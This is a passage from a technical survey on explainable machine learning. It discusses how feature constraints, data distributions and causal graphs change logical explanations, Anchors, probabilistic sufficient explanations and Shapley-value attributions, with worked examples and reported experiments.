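These formulas imply that rules can shorten "why" explanations and lengthen "why not" explanations. A "why" explanation has to hold for every permitted input. Rules reduce the number of permitted inputs, so a sufficient set of features stays sufficient, and some of its features may become unnecessary. A "why not" explanation is a set of features that can be changed to produce a permitted input with a different prediction. Any set that works under the rules also works without them, but a small set that works without the rules may need more features once they apply.

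Gorji and Rubin tried their definition on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries, using 6,945 cases. The data recorded age as seven yes/no features, one per age group, with exactly one "yes" per patient. For a patient in group 1, the explanation without rules had four conditions, which were not being in group 6, not being in group 7, and having particular readings for movement and pupils. When the solver was given the rule that nobody is in two groups at once, "in group 1" could replace the two negative conditions. The four-condition version was still valid and applied to more patients, so Gorji and Rubin kept both. They also point out that treating forbidden inputs as having the opposite prediction, which may seem just as natural, produces the longest explanations. For this patient, the explanation would have listed every age group the patient was not in, and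 done the same for the other categories.

### Learning the rules from data

Some rules are safer than others. *Coverage-based explanations for classifiers* (Cooper and Amgoud) gives examples ranging from "years of work < age" to "California always votes Democratic". The first rule always holds because nobody can have worked for longer than they have lived, but the second could stop holding at the next election.

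Yu and colleagues wanted to obtain rules without asking an expert. They delete the outcome column, which leaves only relations between features. They then pick one feature value, say relationship = husband, and treat it as if it were the class to predict. A MaxSAT solver, which meets all of its hard requirements and as many optional ones as it can, looks for short if-then rules that predict this value without a single error in the training data. One of them is "if married and male, then husband". The search repeats for every value of every feature. Since "if male and not a husband, then not married" is logically the same rule, the program keeps one version and blocks the others. In most experiments they used only rules that involve at most five feature values, because longer ones seldom helped to shorten an explanation. (On a recidivism dataset, though, more than a quarter of the useful rules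 were longer than that.)

They tested the miner on 24 public datasets. They first had to cut numeric features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions of the datasets. The rules' average accuracy on held-out records was above 99%.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks, partly because an if-then rule counts as satisfied by everyone its "if" part doesn't describe, so a rule about a rare group can hardly score badly. There are also many rules, about 2,100 per dataset on average without the length limit. If each fails for 0.9% of new records, a record breaks about 19 rules on average. The failures are probably concentrated in a small number of unusual people, whom the solver treats as impossible. The definition also fails for them, because if the features that break a rule are fixed, no permitted input matches and any prediction counts as guaranteed. Yu and colleagues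 therefore assume in their theorems that the person whose prediction is being explained obeys all the rules, and they suggest discarding rules that do badly on validation data.

Rule mining also can't distinguish impossible combinations from those that are only missing from the data. If the bank's records include no 19-year-old with large savings who borrowed for a television, the mining algorithm may produce a rule that excludes that combination.

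### The census example

Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified version of *adult*, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The model is a decision list, in which the first line that applies settles the prediction:

1. If the person is married, predict at least $50,000.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict less than $50,000.
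3. Otherwise, predict at least $50,000.

The man in the example left school early, is separated, works in a service job and lives outside a family. Line 2 applies to him. Without rules about the features, the only "why" explanation consists of marital status, relationship and sex. Being separated keeps him out of line 1, and the other two values put him in line 2. Changing any one of the three would flip the prediction, so marital status alone is a valid "why not" explanation. If he had been married, the model would have predicted the higher income.

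With a mined rule that a man who lives outside a family is separated, marital status is no longer needed in the "why" explanation, because relationship and sex already determine it. Marital status alone also fails as a "why not" explanation, since a married man living outside a family would break the rule. Yu and colleagues instead give marital status and relationship together as the new "why not" explanation.

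Strictly speaking, that answer needs one more rule. With only the rule above, changing his relationship to "husband" would flip the prediction while he stayed separated, and nothing yet forbids a separated husband. But the miner also finds in the same sample that every husband is married. With both rules in place, the explanations are these:

| Question | No rules | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Why under $50,000? | {marital status, relationship, sex} | {relationship, sex} or {marital status, sex} |
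| Why not $50,000 or more? | {marital status}, {relationship} or {sex} | {marital status, relationship} or {sex} |

The rule about separated men is a bad one. It comes from a sample of six people that includes a single man living outside a family, and plenty of such men have never married. For this reason the method also reports which rules an explanation used. Given {relationship, sex}, the program first checks whether the explanation holds with no rules. It doesn't, because a married man outside a family would fall under line 1. The program then tries removing each rule in turn and leaves out any that the explanation can do without. Here it would drop the rule about husbands and report the rule about separated men, which a reader could then reject. (The explanation itself would survive, since the weaker rule that such men are not married is enough to support it.)

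### How much the rules change

Yu and colleagues computed explanations for decision lists, boosted trees (which add up scores from many small decision trees) and binarized neural networks (whose weights take only two values, so they translate easily into logic). The table gives the average number of features in the smallest explanation on one version of the full *adult* dataset.

| Model | "Why", no rules | "Why", with rules | "Why not", no rules | "Why not", with rules |
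|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Binarized network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

The gains vary. On a lending dataset, "why" explanations for boosted trees averaged 1.99 features without the rules and 1.80 with them, while in some extreme cases elsewhere the smallest explanation fell from 17 features to 2. The rules added little computing time, and for networks they reduced the average time for a "why" explanation from 196 to 152 milliseconds. "Why not" explanations became slower for all three kinds of model, especially boosted trees, where the average time rose from 97 to 151 milliseconds.

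The shorter explanation isn't necessarily easier to understand. Some of what the seven-feature explanation stated outright is now in the rules, and a reader who doesn't know them can't see why three features are enough. The "why not" column is more persuasive evidence for using rules. Without them, a single change was always enough to flip the decision list's income prediction, but at least some of those changes contradicted a pattern that held throughout the training data.

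A contrastive explanation is also fragile because it guarantees only one input with a different prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues strengthen it by also specifying which features to keep at their current values, so that the new prediction holds for any values of the remaining features. In their three-feature example, setting feature 2 to 1 and keeping feature 1 at 1 gives an output of 1 for any value of feature 3. Across 3,755 predictions by tree models, these explanations changed about 2 features on average and kept about 8 fixed. But the definition still ranges over the whole feature space, so an explanation may cover only inputs that could never occur.

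### Judging other explanation methods by the same rules

The solver can also check explanations that other methods produce. Yu and colleagues did this for SHAP, Anchors and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a black box's outputs near a given input. From LIME and SHAP they took the features whose scores supported the prediction. They counted an explanation as correct if fixing its features guaranteed the prediction, first over all inputs and then over only those that obey the mined rules.

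| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Both rounds tested the same explanations. Adding the rules could only make the test easier, because rules remove counterexamples and never add any. The experiment shows that this effect was large, since most of the apparent failures of SHAP and Anchors depended on inputs that the rules exclude. If some of those rules are wrong, the second round's figures make the explanations look better than they are.

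The test is also somewhat mismatched to these methods. LIME and SHAP score features but don't guarantee that any set of them is sufficient, and Anchors is designed to find sets that are sufficient with high probability, not certainty. A method that names many features will pass more easily, and most of the correct explanations from all three methods were much longer than necessary.

### When a rule brings in a feature the model never uses

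Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that the constrained definition has an awkward consequence. In their example, a classifier takes two features and outputs 1 exactly when feature 1 is 0, regardless of feature 2. A rule excludes one of the four inputs.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
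| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

For the input (0, 0), the only "why" explanation without the rule is that feature 1 is 0. Adding the rule makes "feature 2 is 0" a second valid explanation, because (0, 0) is the only permitted input where feature 2 is 0, and its output is 1. This second explanation is logically correct, but Cooper and Amgoud call it superfluous.

Conditional sampling has the same effect on Shapley values, and the problem also affects boxes. If precision is measured only on permitted inputs, the box that fixes feature 2 at 0 and leaves feature 1 free is fully precise, even though it contains the forbidden input (1, 0), which has the wrong output.

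Yu and colleagues noticed that adding rules can make a feature value a complete explanation for a prediction that it counts against in the model. In their example, the output is 1 when at least two of the three features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 0). Without rules, the only explanation is that $a$ and $b$ are 1. With the rules that $a$ and $b$ must both be 1 whenever $c$ is 0, "because $c$ is 0" becomes a complete explanation.

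Rules can also make explanations redundant. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for anyone who is female or pregnant, and a rule allows only women to be pregnant. The output for a pregnant woman then has two explanations, "female" and "pregnant", but the second is a special case of the first. In larger examples, the number of redundant explanations can become very large. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that reads only its last feature and outputs that feature's value. A rule sets this feature to 1 if the number of other features equal to 1 reaches a threshold of about half, and to 0 otherwise. For an input made up entirely of ones, any group of other features that reaches the threshold is an explanation. There are 126 groups of the minimum size with 10 features, and 92,378 with 20.

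### Keeping the explanation that covers most

Cooper and Amgoud remove these extra explanations by comparing their coverage, meaning the set of permitted inputs an explanation applies to rather than its share of the data. They keep an explanation only if no other valid explanation covers all the same inputs and at least one more.

In the two-feature table, "feature 1 is 0" covers (0, 0) and (0, 1), while "feature 2 is 0" covers only (0, 0), so the method drops the second explanation as superfluous. Similarly, "female" covers every woman, so it eliminates "pregnant". In the example with 20 features, the explanation that uses only the last feature eliminates all 92,378 groups. If several minimal explanations cover the same inputs, the strictest version of the method keeps only one.

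Gorji and Rubin had considered such a requirement and decided against it, because it can rule out the shorter explanation. For their head-injury patient, it would rule out the three-condition explanation in favor of the four-condition one, because "not in group 6 or 7" applies to more people than "in group 1".

A more basic limitation is that coverage doesn't depend on which features the model uses. If a rule makes two features always equal and the classifier uses only one of them, the explanations citing each feature cover the same inputs. Coverage therefore can't distinguish them, and the method may keep the one that cites the unused feature as its representative.

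The remedy is also hard to compute. Checking that a set of features guarantees a prediction means showing that no counterexample exists, which is a co-NP-complete problem of the kind SAT solvers handle. Checking that the explanation also passes the coverage comparison means finding a reason to reject each rival, and some of those reasons are counterexamples that the solver has to search for. This nesting of one search inside another makes the problem complete for $\Pi_2^P$, a class one level higher. Finding one such explanation for $n$ features takes at most $n$ of these harder checks. Marques-Silva objects to treating theoretical hardness as a practical barrier, since SAT solvers routinely settle formulas with millions of variables, but those formulas don't involve the nested search. Less is known about counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive a different prediction. According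 to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), the effect of plausibility constraints on their complexity is largely unknown, though the constraints seem to make this computation hard too.

Cooper and Amgoud offer a version that needs less computation because it checks only a sample of permitted inputs. With $m$ records and $n$ features, it takes on the order of $m^2n^2$ steps and needs only the classifier's outputs. But its explanations of different decisions can contradict each other. If the sample has no platypus, one explanation might be that a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young, and another that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. The two conflict for a platypus, which does both.

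### Rules and fairness

Whether the rules are applied matters when someone uses explanations to judge discrimination. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) calls a decision fair if at least one explanation that remains after the coverage comparison includes no protected feature, such as sex or race.

Ignoring a rule can make a fair decision look unfair. In one example, a free training course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. Without rules, the explanation for admitting someone has to include the fact that she is not on maternity leave, and maternity leave is a protected feature. With the rule that only employed people can be on maternity leave, "not employed" is enough.

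The opposite can happen too. An adoption agency approves a couple if the child is of the same race as both parents, or if the child matches neither parent but the parents match each other. When all three match, the explanation without rules is that the child matches both parents, which Cooper and Bousdira stipulate to be a legitimate criterion. However, if two of the three pairs match, the third must match too. With this rule added, the agency's policy is equivalent to approving a couple exactly when the parents are of the same race, and the only explanation is that the parents match.

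Their hardest case is a company that lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, except for part-time employees who took leave both before and after the birth. The policy never mentions sex, but women who give birth must take both periods of leave, and part-time men cannot take both. Suppose the company refuses a part-time woman who took both periods. The company's stated grounds, "part-time and took both periods", are a valid explanation, but they apply only to women who took leave. "Female and part-time" covers those women and also part-time women who took no leave, whom the company refuses as well. Because the explanation that mentions her sex covers more cases, the coverage comparison keeps it and discards the stated grounds.

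Cooper and Bousdira reasonably count this decision as unfair, because no part-time woman can qualify, while a part-time man can qualify by taking one period of leave. The policy would pass the simpler test of changing only a person's sex and checking whether the decision changes, because its code never refers to sex. The surviving explanation is faithful to the data because it correctly describes whom the policy excludes among people who can exist, but it does not describe how the program reaches its decision.

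## Weighting inputs by how likely they are

A rule either permits an input or forbids it, but most dependencies between features make some inputs unlikely rather than impossible. One can instead weight each input by how often the data-generating process produces it. An explanation then has to hold for most of the inputs that people really submit, and a failure on a very rare input barely counts against it. In the earlier example, a fully precise box had to exclude 18% of people because of inputs that occur once in 50 billion cases. If the box only had to be 95% precise over real people, it could cover everyone.

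### Anchors and the source of its precision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for short rules that make a prediction very likely without guaranteeing it. On data from LendingClub, for example, one such rule is that the model predicts a bad loan if the applicant's FICO score (a US credit rating) is 649 or lower. For a rule $A$ that applies to the input $x$, they define

$$\text{precision}(A) = P_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big(f(z) = f(x)\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\big(A \text{ applies to } z\big),$$

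where $z$ is an altered version of the input and $D$ is the perturbation distribution, which determines what alterations the method tries. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It spends most of its samples on the candidates that look best, and stops once it is confident that some rule reaches the target precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. Among the rules that qualify, it keeps the one with the largest coverage.

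For tabular data, the program keeps the values that the rule fixes and copies the rest of the row from a randomly chosen record. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the same procedure for an earlier version of the method. This is marginal sampling, although the notation $D(\cdot \mid A)$ looks like conditioning. If a rule fixes age at 22, the savings value can come from a 60-year-old's record.

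The stated precision can therefore be too high or too low for real people. Suppose a bank's model rejects only applicants who have both an open debt-collection case and a past default, and that 4% of all applicants have a past default, compared with 80% of those with an open case. The model approves a woman who has an open case and no past default, and the rule proposed to explain this is "if there is an open case, approve". Marginal sampling gives the rule a precision of 96%, because 96% of randomly chosen records show no default, but the rule is right for only 20% of real applicants with an open case.

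The two-feature model shows the opposite error. Suppose the model returns "positive" whenever feature 1 is above 0, and both features equal 2 in the usual input. A rule that fixes only feature 2 then has a precision of 50% under marginal sampling. But when feature 2 is 2, feature 1 averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so more than 99.99% of real inputs with that value are positive. Whether this is an error depends on the explanation's purpose, because conditional sampling would accept "feature 2 is 2" as a sufficient explanation for a model that ignores feature 2. Logical explanations had the same problem once they took rules into account.

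Ribeiro and colleagues tested their anchors on held-out records, in which the features depend on each other as they do in the world. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and only two of the nine averages fell below the 95% target. Marginal sampling did little harm on average in these tests, although individual rules could still have been as bad as the one about debt collection.

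Images are harder, because the method tests whether some segments of a picture are sufficient by pasting another picture over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the results look bizarre, but they revealed something about an image classifier that realistic pictures would have hidden. The classifier still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence when the animal was underwater or had a human body, so its prediction depended less on legs and a plausible setting than a person's would.

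Anchors is still in use, and its main practical drawback is that it is slow. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) made it almost nine times faster at explaining the language model Llama 3 by reusing partial rules from earlier explanations. This version alters inputs the same way as the original, so its precision figures mean the same thing.

### Drawing realistic images

David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, replaced the pasted pictures with realistic ones. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, learns to turn random numbers into images while a second learns to distinguish those images from real ones. To alter an image, the program adjusts the random numbers until the generated picture closely matches the segments that the rule fixes. It then pastes the original segments over the generated picture and passes the result to the classifier.

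David and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using one image per digit, each cut into 15 segments. The average anchor shrank from 4.2 segments to 1.63, and precision rose from 98.2% to 99.3%. An explanation took 1.6 minutes on average with their fastest version and 35 minutes with a slower one, compared with 5 seconds for the original method. The precision figures are hard to compare because they apparently measured each method on its own altered images.

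David and colleagues also give a less favorable explanation for the shorter anchors. If the fixed segments contain a curve that occurs only in a 2, the generator can draw only 2s, and any accurate classifier will label them correctly. A classifier that ignored the curve and recognized 2s by other strokes would get the same anchor. The segments may therefore merely correlate with the pixels that produce the prediction.

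### The probability of the same decision

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, work with the data distribution directly. If $C$ is the class that the model assigns, the same-decision probability of a set of features $S$ is

$$\text{SDP}(S) = P\big(C(x_S, X_{\bar S}) = C(x) \mid X_S = x_S\big).$$

The same-decision probability (SDP) is the precision of an anchor under conditional sampling. If every input has nonzero probability, requiring an SDP of exactly 1 recovers the logical "why" explanation.

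Calculating it requires a model of how the features are distributed. Wang and colleagues learn one from the data in the form of a probabilistic circuit, whose structure makes many conditional probabilities easy to compute exactly. The SDP remains hard to compute even so, and they search instead for the set of at most $k$ features that gives the highest expected output. They prove that a high expected output implies a high SDP. For a positive decision with threshold $T$,

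$$\text{SDP}(S) > \frac{\text{EP}(S) - T}{U(S) - T},$$

where EP is the expected output given the fixed features and $U$ is the highest output possible with them fixed. Say the threshold is 0.5, the expected output is 0.9 and the maximum is 1. Inputs that fail contribute less than 0.5 to the average, and inputs that pass contribute at most 1. If only 80% passed, the average would stay below 0.9, so more than 80% must pass.

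Wang and colleagues compared their method with Anchors on a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. Anchors aimed for a precision of 95%, but its explanations had an average SDP of only 0.66 over 50 test images. The new method's sets of pixels averaged 0.86 at the same size and 0.99 with ten pixels. On the *adult* census data, Anchors did as well as the new method at a similar size, with an average SDP of 0.98 from about two features. Logical explanations of the same predictions needed 4.3 of the 11 features on average.

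Wang and colleagues estimated these probabilities by sampling from the circuit that their method uses, which favors their method, but a gap between 0.95 and 0.66 is still large. A likely reason for the contrast between the two datasets is that neighboring pixels depend on each other far more strongly than census columns do.

### Sufficient rules

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, extend the idea to numeric features and predictions, and turn the explanations into boxes, which give a range of values for each feature in $S$. For a numeric prediction $y$, "the same decision" means an output whose squared distance from $y$ is at most a chosen threshold $t$. They estimate the probability of the same decision with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. When a tree splits on a feature outside $S$, the program follows both branches,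 so that only the features in $S$ narrow down the set of comparable training records. The program can use either a model's predictions or the real outcomes. If it uses the real outcomes, the explanation describes the data rather than a model.

A sufficient rule is then the largest box over the features in $S$ in which the SDP is at least 90% at every point. This is stricter than the Anchors criterion, which only requires high precision on average. Anchors can therefore accept a rule that covers ages 20 to 60 with an average precision of 95% but is wrong about everyone aged 59 or 60.

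Amoukou and Brunel compared the two methods on three datasets. To test stability, they took 100 people from each dataset and made 50 copies of each person, adding random noise too small to change the prediction. They then counted how many different rules each method gave for the copies of one person.

| | Recidivism (Compas) | Health survey (Nhanesi) | Employee attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on new records: Anchors | 92% | 96% | 95% |
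| Correct on new records: sufficient rules | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| Coverage: Anchors | 23% | 31% | 74% |
| Coverage: sufficient rules | 30% | 41% | 76% |
| Different rules per person: Anchors | 10 | 6.83 | 14 |
| Different rules per person: sufficient rules | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The differences in accuracy are small, as expected from the results Ribeiro and colleagues reported on held-out records. The difference in stability is very large, but marginal sampling is probably not its main cause. On the recidivism data, Anchors gave an average of 7 different rules per person even when Amoukou and Brunel added no noise. The Anchors search draws new random samples on every run, whereas sufficient rules come from a forest that stays the same once fitted. Seven different reasons for one prediction are a serious problem for someone denied bail, but a more careful search might fix much of it without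 changing the distribution.

### Conditional Shapley values

The same change of distribution turns marginal Shapley values into conditional ones, where $v(S)$ is the model's average output for people who share the known feature values. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, note that this average is the guess at the model's output that minimizes expected squared error when only those features are known. They modified KernelSHAP to estimate these averages, for example by fitting a normal distribution to the features or by weighting training records more heavily when they resemble the person on the known features.

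The two-feature example needs only one new number. The model outputs feature 1, both features are 2 and their correlation is 0.9. For standard normal features, the expected value of feature 1 given feature 2 is the correlation times the value of feature 2, so

$$v(\{2\}) = \mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = 2] = 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8.$$

Under marginal sampling this value was 0. The contributions are now as follows:

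| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | 2 | 0 |
| Feature 2 first | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Feature 2 gets 45% of the credit although the model never uses it. With a correlation of $\rho$, the scores for this input are $2 - \rho$ and $\rho$, so at 0.99 the two features get nearly equal scores. The scores change with the population even though the model stays the same.

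Aas and colleagues tested their estimates on simulated data. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, the original KernelSHAP was less accurate than all of their new versions once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features, the original's average error was 1.18, against 0.20 for the best new version. Error here means distance from the exact conditional scores, so these results show that the new methods approximate the conditional definition well, but not that the definition is right. The experiments of Janzing and colleagues likewise couldn't establish that marginal sampling is right.

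The choice of method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts. The conditional method and the original KernelSHAP agreed closely on features that were nearly independent of the others, but disagreed sharply on the highest checking balance, which was related to many of them. To make the scores easier to read, the team sorted related features into 12 groups and added up the scores in each. For one customer, the same group was the strongest reason to expect a default under the conditional method and the strongest reason not to under the original KernelSHAP.

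Grouping helps when all the dependence lies inside a group. In the two-feature example, the pair gets a score of 2 under either method. The mortgage groups still depended on one another, so adding their scores could not remove the disagreement.

### Credit for features the model ignores

Changing feature 2 would not change an applicant's result, but an applicant who sees a score of 0.9 for it will naturally think it would. For people who want an explanation of the model, this is reason enough to reject conditional scores.

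Kumar and colleagues derive a further problem for features that duplicate each other. If we add an exact copy of feature 2 to the example, feature 1 comes first in only a third of the orders, so its score drops from 1.1 to 0.8, and feature 2 and its copy get 0.6 each. The two columns that the model ignores now have a combined score of 1.2, which is more than the score of the one column it uses. With nine identical columns instead of two, feature 1 would score only 0.38. Under marginal sampling, the copies would score zero and the other scores would not change. Kumar and colleagues point out that two auditors of the same model can therefore report different scores for a sensitive feature because one of them included a column that duplicates it.

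The main reply, made in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020), is that a conditional score measures how the model depends on the information in a feature, whatever the model's formula looks like. The manifold is the part of the feature space where real data lie, and the paper calls conditional scores "on-manifold" and marginal ones "off-manifold".

They argue that the formula is a poor guide because a developer can rewrite it. Suppose a model uses sex, and the other features together determine a person's sex. The developer can replace sex in the formula with an expression in those other features. The new model does not use the sex column but gives every real person the same prediction as the original. Its marginal score for sex is zero, while its conditional scores are the same as the original's.

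Frye and colleagues tried a version of this on census records of about 49,000 people. They trained a neural network to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then trained it further, penalizing any change in output when only the sex entry changed. The new network was as accurate as the old one and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Its marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, but its conditional score stayed close to the original network's.

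This matters for finding proxies, which are permitted features that stand in for a forbidden one. The standard example, which Kumar and colleagues also use, is redlining. Lenders refused loans based on neighborhood, which was correlated with race. If a model uses only neighborhood, race would have a marginal score of zero but a nonzero conditional score.

However, a conditional score can't establish that a model is using a proxy. Suppose men in the data work longer hours and a model looks only at hours. Sex will still get a nonzero score, because it carries information about hours and therefore about the prediction. The value $v(\{\text{sex}\})$, which enters the score, is the average prediction for people of that sex, and an auditor could compute it without Shapley values. The score is a reason to look further, but the auditor still has to decide whether hours are a legitimate ground for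 the prediction or a substitute for sex.

Scientists have a more straightforward use for conditional scores. If a model has learned the true probability of an outcome, $v(S)$ equals the real probability of that outcome given the features in $S$, and the scores describe how informative each feature is about the outcome itself. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that uses ten yes/no answers from a drug-use survey to predict whether a person has taken LSD. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and scored each answer by how much accuracy it added. The original forest's conditional scores agreed with the scores from retraining, but its marginal scores did not. This is good evidence for using conditional sampling to find which answers carry information about LSD use.

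### Trying to have both

Marginal sampling can still give credit to unused features even if we discard every draw that falls outside the plausible region. Suppose that region is the 95% ellipse in the two-feature example. When feature 2 is 2, we keep only draws of feature 1 between about 1.2 and 2.4, which average about 1.6. The scores become 1.2 for feature 1 and 0.8 for feature 2. Feature 2 gets credit again because its value determines which draws we keep.

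*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* keeps the conditional score and splits it into two parts. Suppose the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ comes next and $R$ stands for the features still unknown. The contribution of feature $i$ is then the sum of

$$\text{model effect} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) \mid x_S],$$

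$$\text{dependence effect} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S, x_i] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S].$$

The model effect comes from entering the new value while the guess about the remaining features stays as it was. The dependence effect comes from revising that guess in light of the new value. Averaged over the two orders, the example gives:

| | Model effect | Dependence effect | Conditional score | Marginal score |
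|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A feature that the model ignores always has a model effect of zero, so a reader can see that feature 2 matters only through what it reveals about feature 1. For the retrained census network, the same split should attribute nearly all of the score for sex to dependence, which an auditor looking for proxies would want to know.

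One drawback of the split is that the model effect understates how much this model relies on feature 1, the only feature it uses. The effect is 1.1 rather than 2 because, in one of the two orders, 1.8 of the credit has already gone to feature 2. Calculating the model effect also combines the new value with draws that are not conditioned on that value, which reintroduces implausible inputs. The dependence effect still requires the conditional distributions, so calculating both parts involves the difficulties of both kinds of sampling.

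The paper motivates the split with two examples that use the same model, whose output depends only on the first of two related features. In a court, the first feature is whether a convict has reoffended before, and the second is race. The convict is entitled to see that race has no effect in the model. In a hospital, the first feature is a high heart rate, the second is obesity, and the output is the risk of a heart attack. Here the paper would give obesity part of the credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

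The hospital argument depends on the causal claim that obesity raises the heart rate, which the conditional score does not contain. If the model used obesity and ignored heart rate, the dependence effect would credit heart rate in the same way, although a drug that slows the heart would not make the patient thinner. The paper acknowledges that causal relations would be more intuitive, but uses statistical dependence because causal knowledge is often unavailable.

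## Using causal direction in attribution scores

Conditional scores depend on how often feature values occur together, but not on which feature affects which. In the two-feature example, $v(\{2\})$ is 1.8 regardless of what produced the correlation of 0.9, so even with a perfect estimate of the distribution, we can't determine which feature would change if we changed the other.

### Letting the effects follow

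Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, add the missing information with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects. Their value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

Janzing and colleagues start from nearly the same expression, but they intervene on the model's inputs, where changing one input has no effect on the others. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features, so if obesity raises heart rate, setting obesity also changes the heart rate the model receives.

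When the graph is complete and has no hidden common causes, the program works through the features from causes to effects. It keeps the known features at their values and draws each unknown feature given the current values of its direct causes. It then runs the model on the results and averages the outputs. The inputs can still be implausible, because fixing a feature does not affect how the program draws that feature's causes. For example, setting relationship to "husband" does not change how the program draws sex, so some of the draws will be female husbands.

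In the two-feature example, the model outputs feature 1, and both features equal 2. Only $v(\{2\})$ depends on the causal structure. If feature 1 causes feature 2, or a hidden cause drives both, setting feature 2 leaves feature 1 at its average of 0, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$. If feature 2 causes feature 1, setting feature 2 to 2 moves feature 1 to 1.8 on average, so $v(\{2\}) = 1.8$. The table gives the scores of feature 1 and feature 2, in that order. The last column is for a method described below.

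| Causal story | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 causes feature 2 | 2, 0 | 1.1, 0.9 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A hidden cause drives both | 2, 0 | 1.1, 0.9 | 2, 0 | 1.1, 0.9 |
| Feature 2 causes feature 1 | 2, 0 | 1.1, 0.9 | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 1.8 |
| Each affects the other | 2, 0 | 1.1, 0.9 | 1.1, 0.9 | 1.1, 0.9 |

Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution in two. Suppose the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ comes next and $R$ stands for the rest. Then

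$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)],$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S, x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)].$$

This is the earlier split into a model effect and a dependence effect, with interventions in place of observations. If feature 2 causes feature 1, the 1.1 is all direct and the 0.9 is all indirect. Using interventions also fixes the problem with the hospital example. If obesity raises heart rate, obesity gets indirect credit from a model that uses only heart rate, but heart rate gets no credit from a model that uses only obesity.

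Few people can draw a complete causal graph for a real dataset. Heskes and colleagues therefore let the user sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. For each group, the user must also say whether the remaining dependence between its members comes from a hidden common cause or from the members affecting each other. Fixing one member changes the others only in the second case. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, takes causal information in this form.

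Putting every feature into a single group reproduces the older methods. The result is the marginal scores if hidden causes explain all the dependence between features, and the conditional scores if the features all affect each other. Anyone who reads either kind of score as a statement about the world is therefore assuming the matching causal structure, and neither structure is likely to hold for age, job and savings.

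Heskes and colleagues illustrate the method with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They specified a causal order in which the long-term trend comes before the season and the season before the weather. They then compared October 10 and December 3, 2012, two days with temperatures of about 13°C. The model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. Causal scores attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, and they differed between the two days because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

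That seems closer to how a person would explain the two days, and Heskes and colleagues support it with psychological work on how people compare events with what is normal. But the example has no correct answer to check the scores against, and the researchers leave it to future user studies to test whether causal scores meet people's needs.

### Revealing causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already brought causal knowledge into the scores differently. They keep conditional sampling but give up the symmetry condition, averaging only over orders in which known causes are revealed before their effects. Averaging over all orders splits credit equally between two features that carry the same information, but if one causes the other, an analyst might prefer to credit the cause alone.

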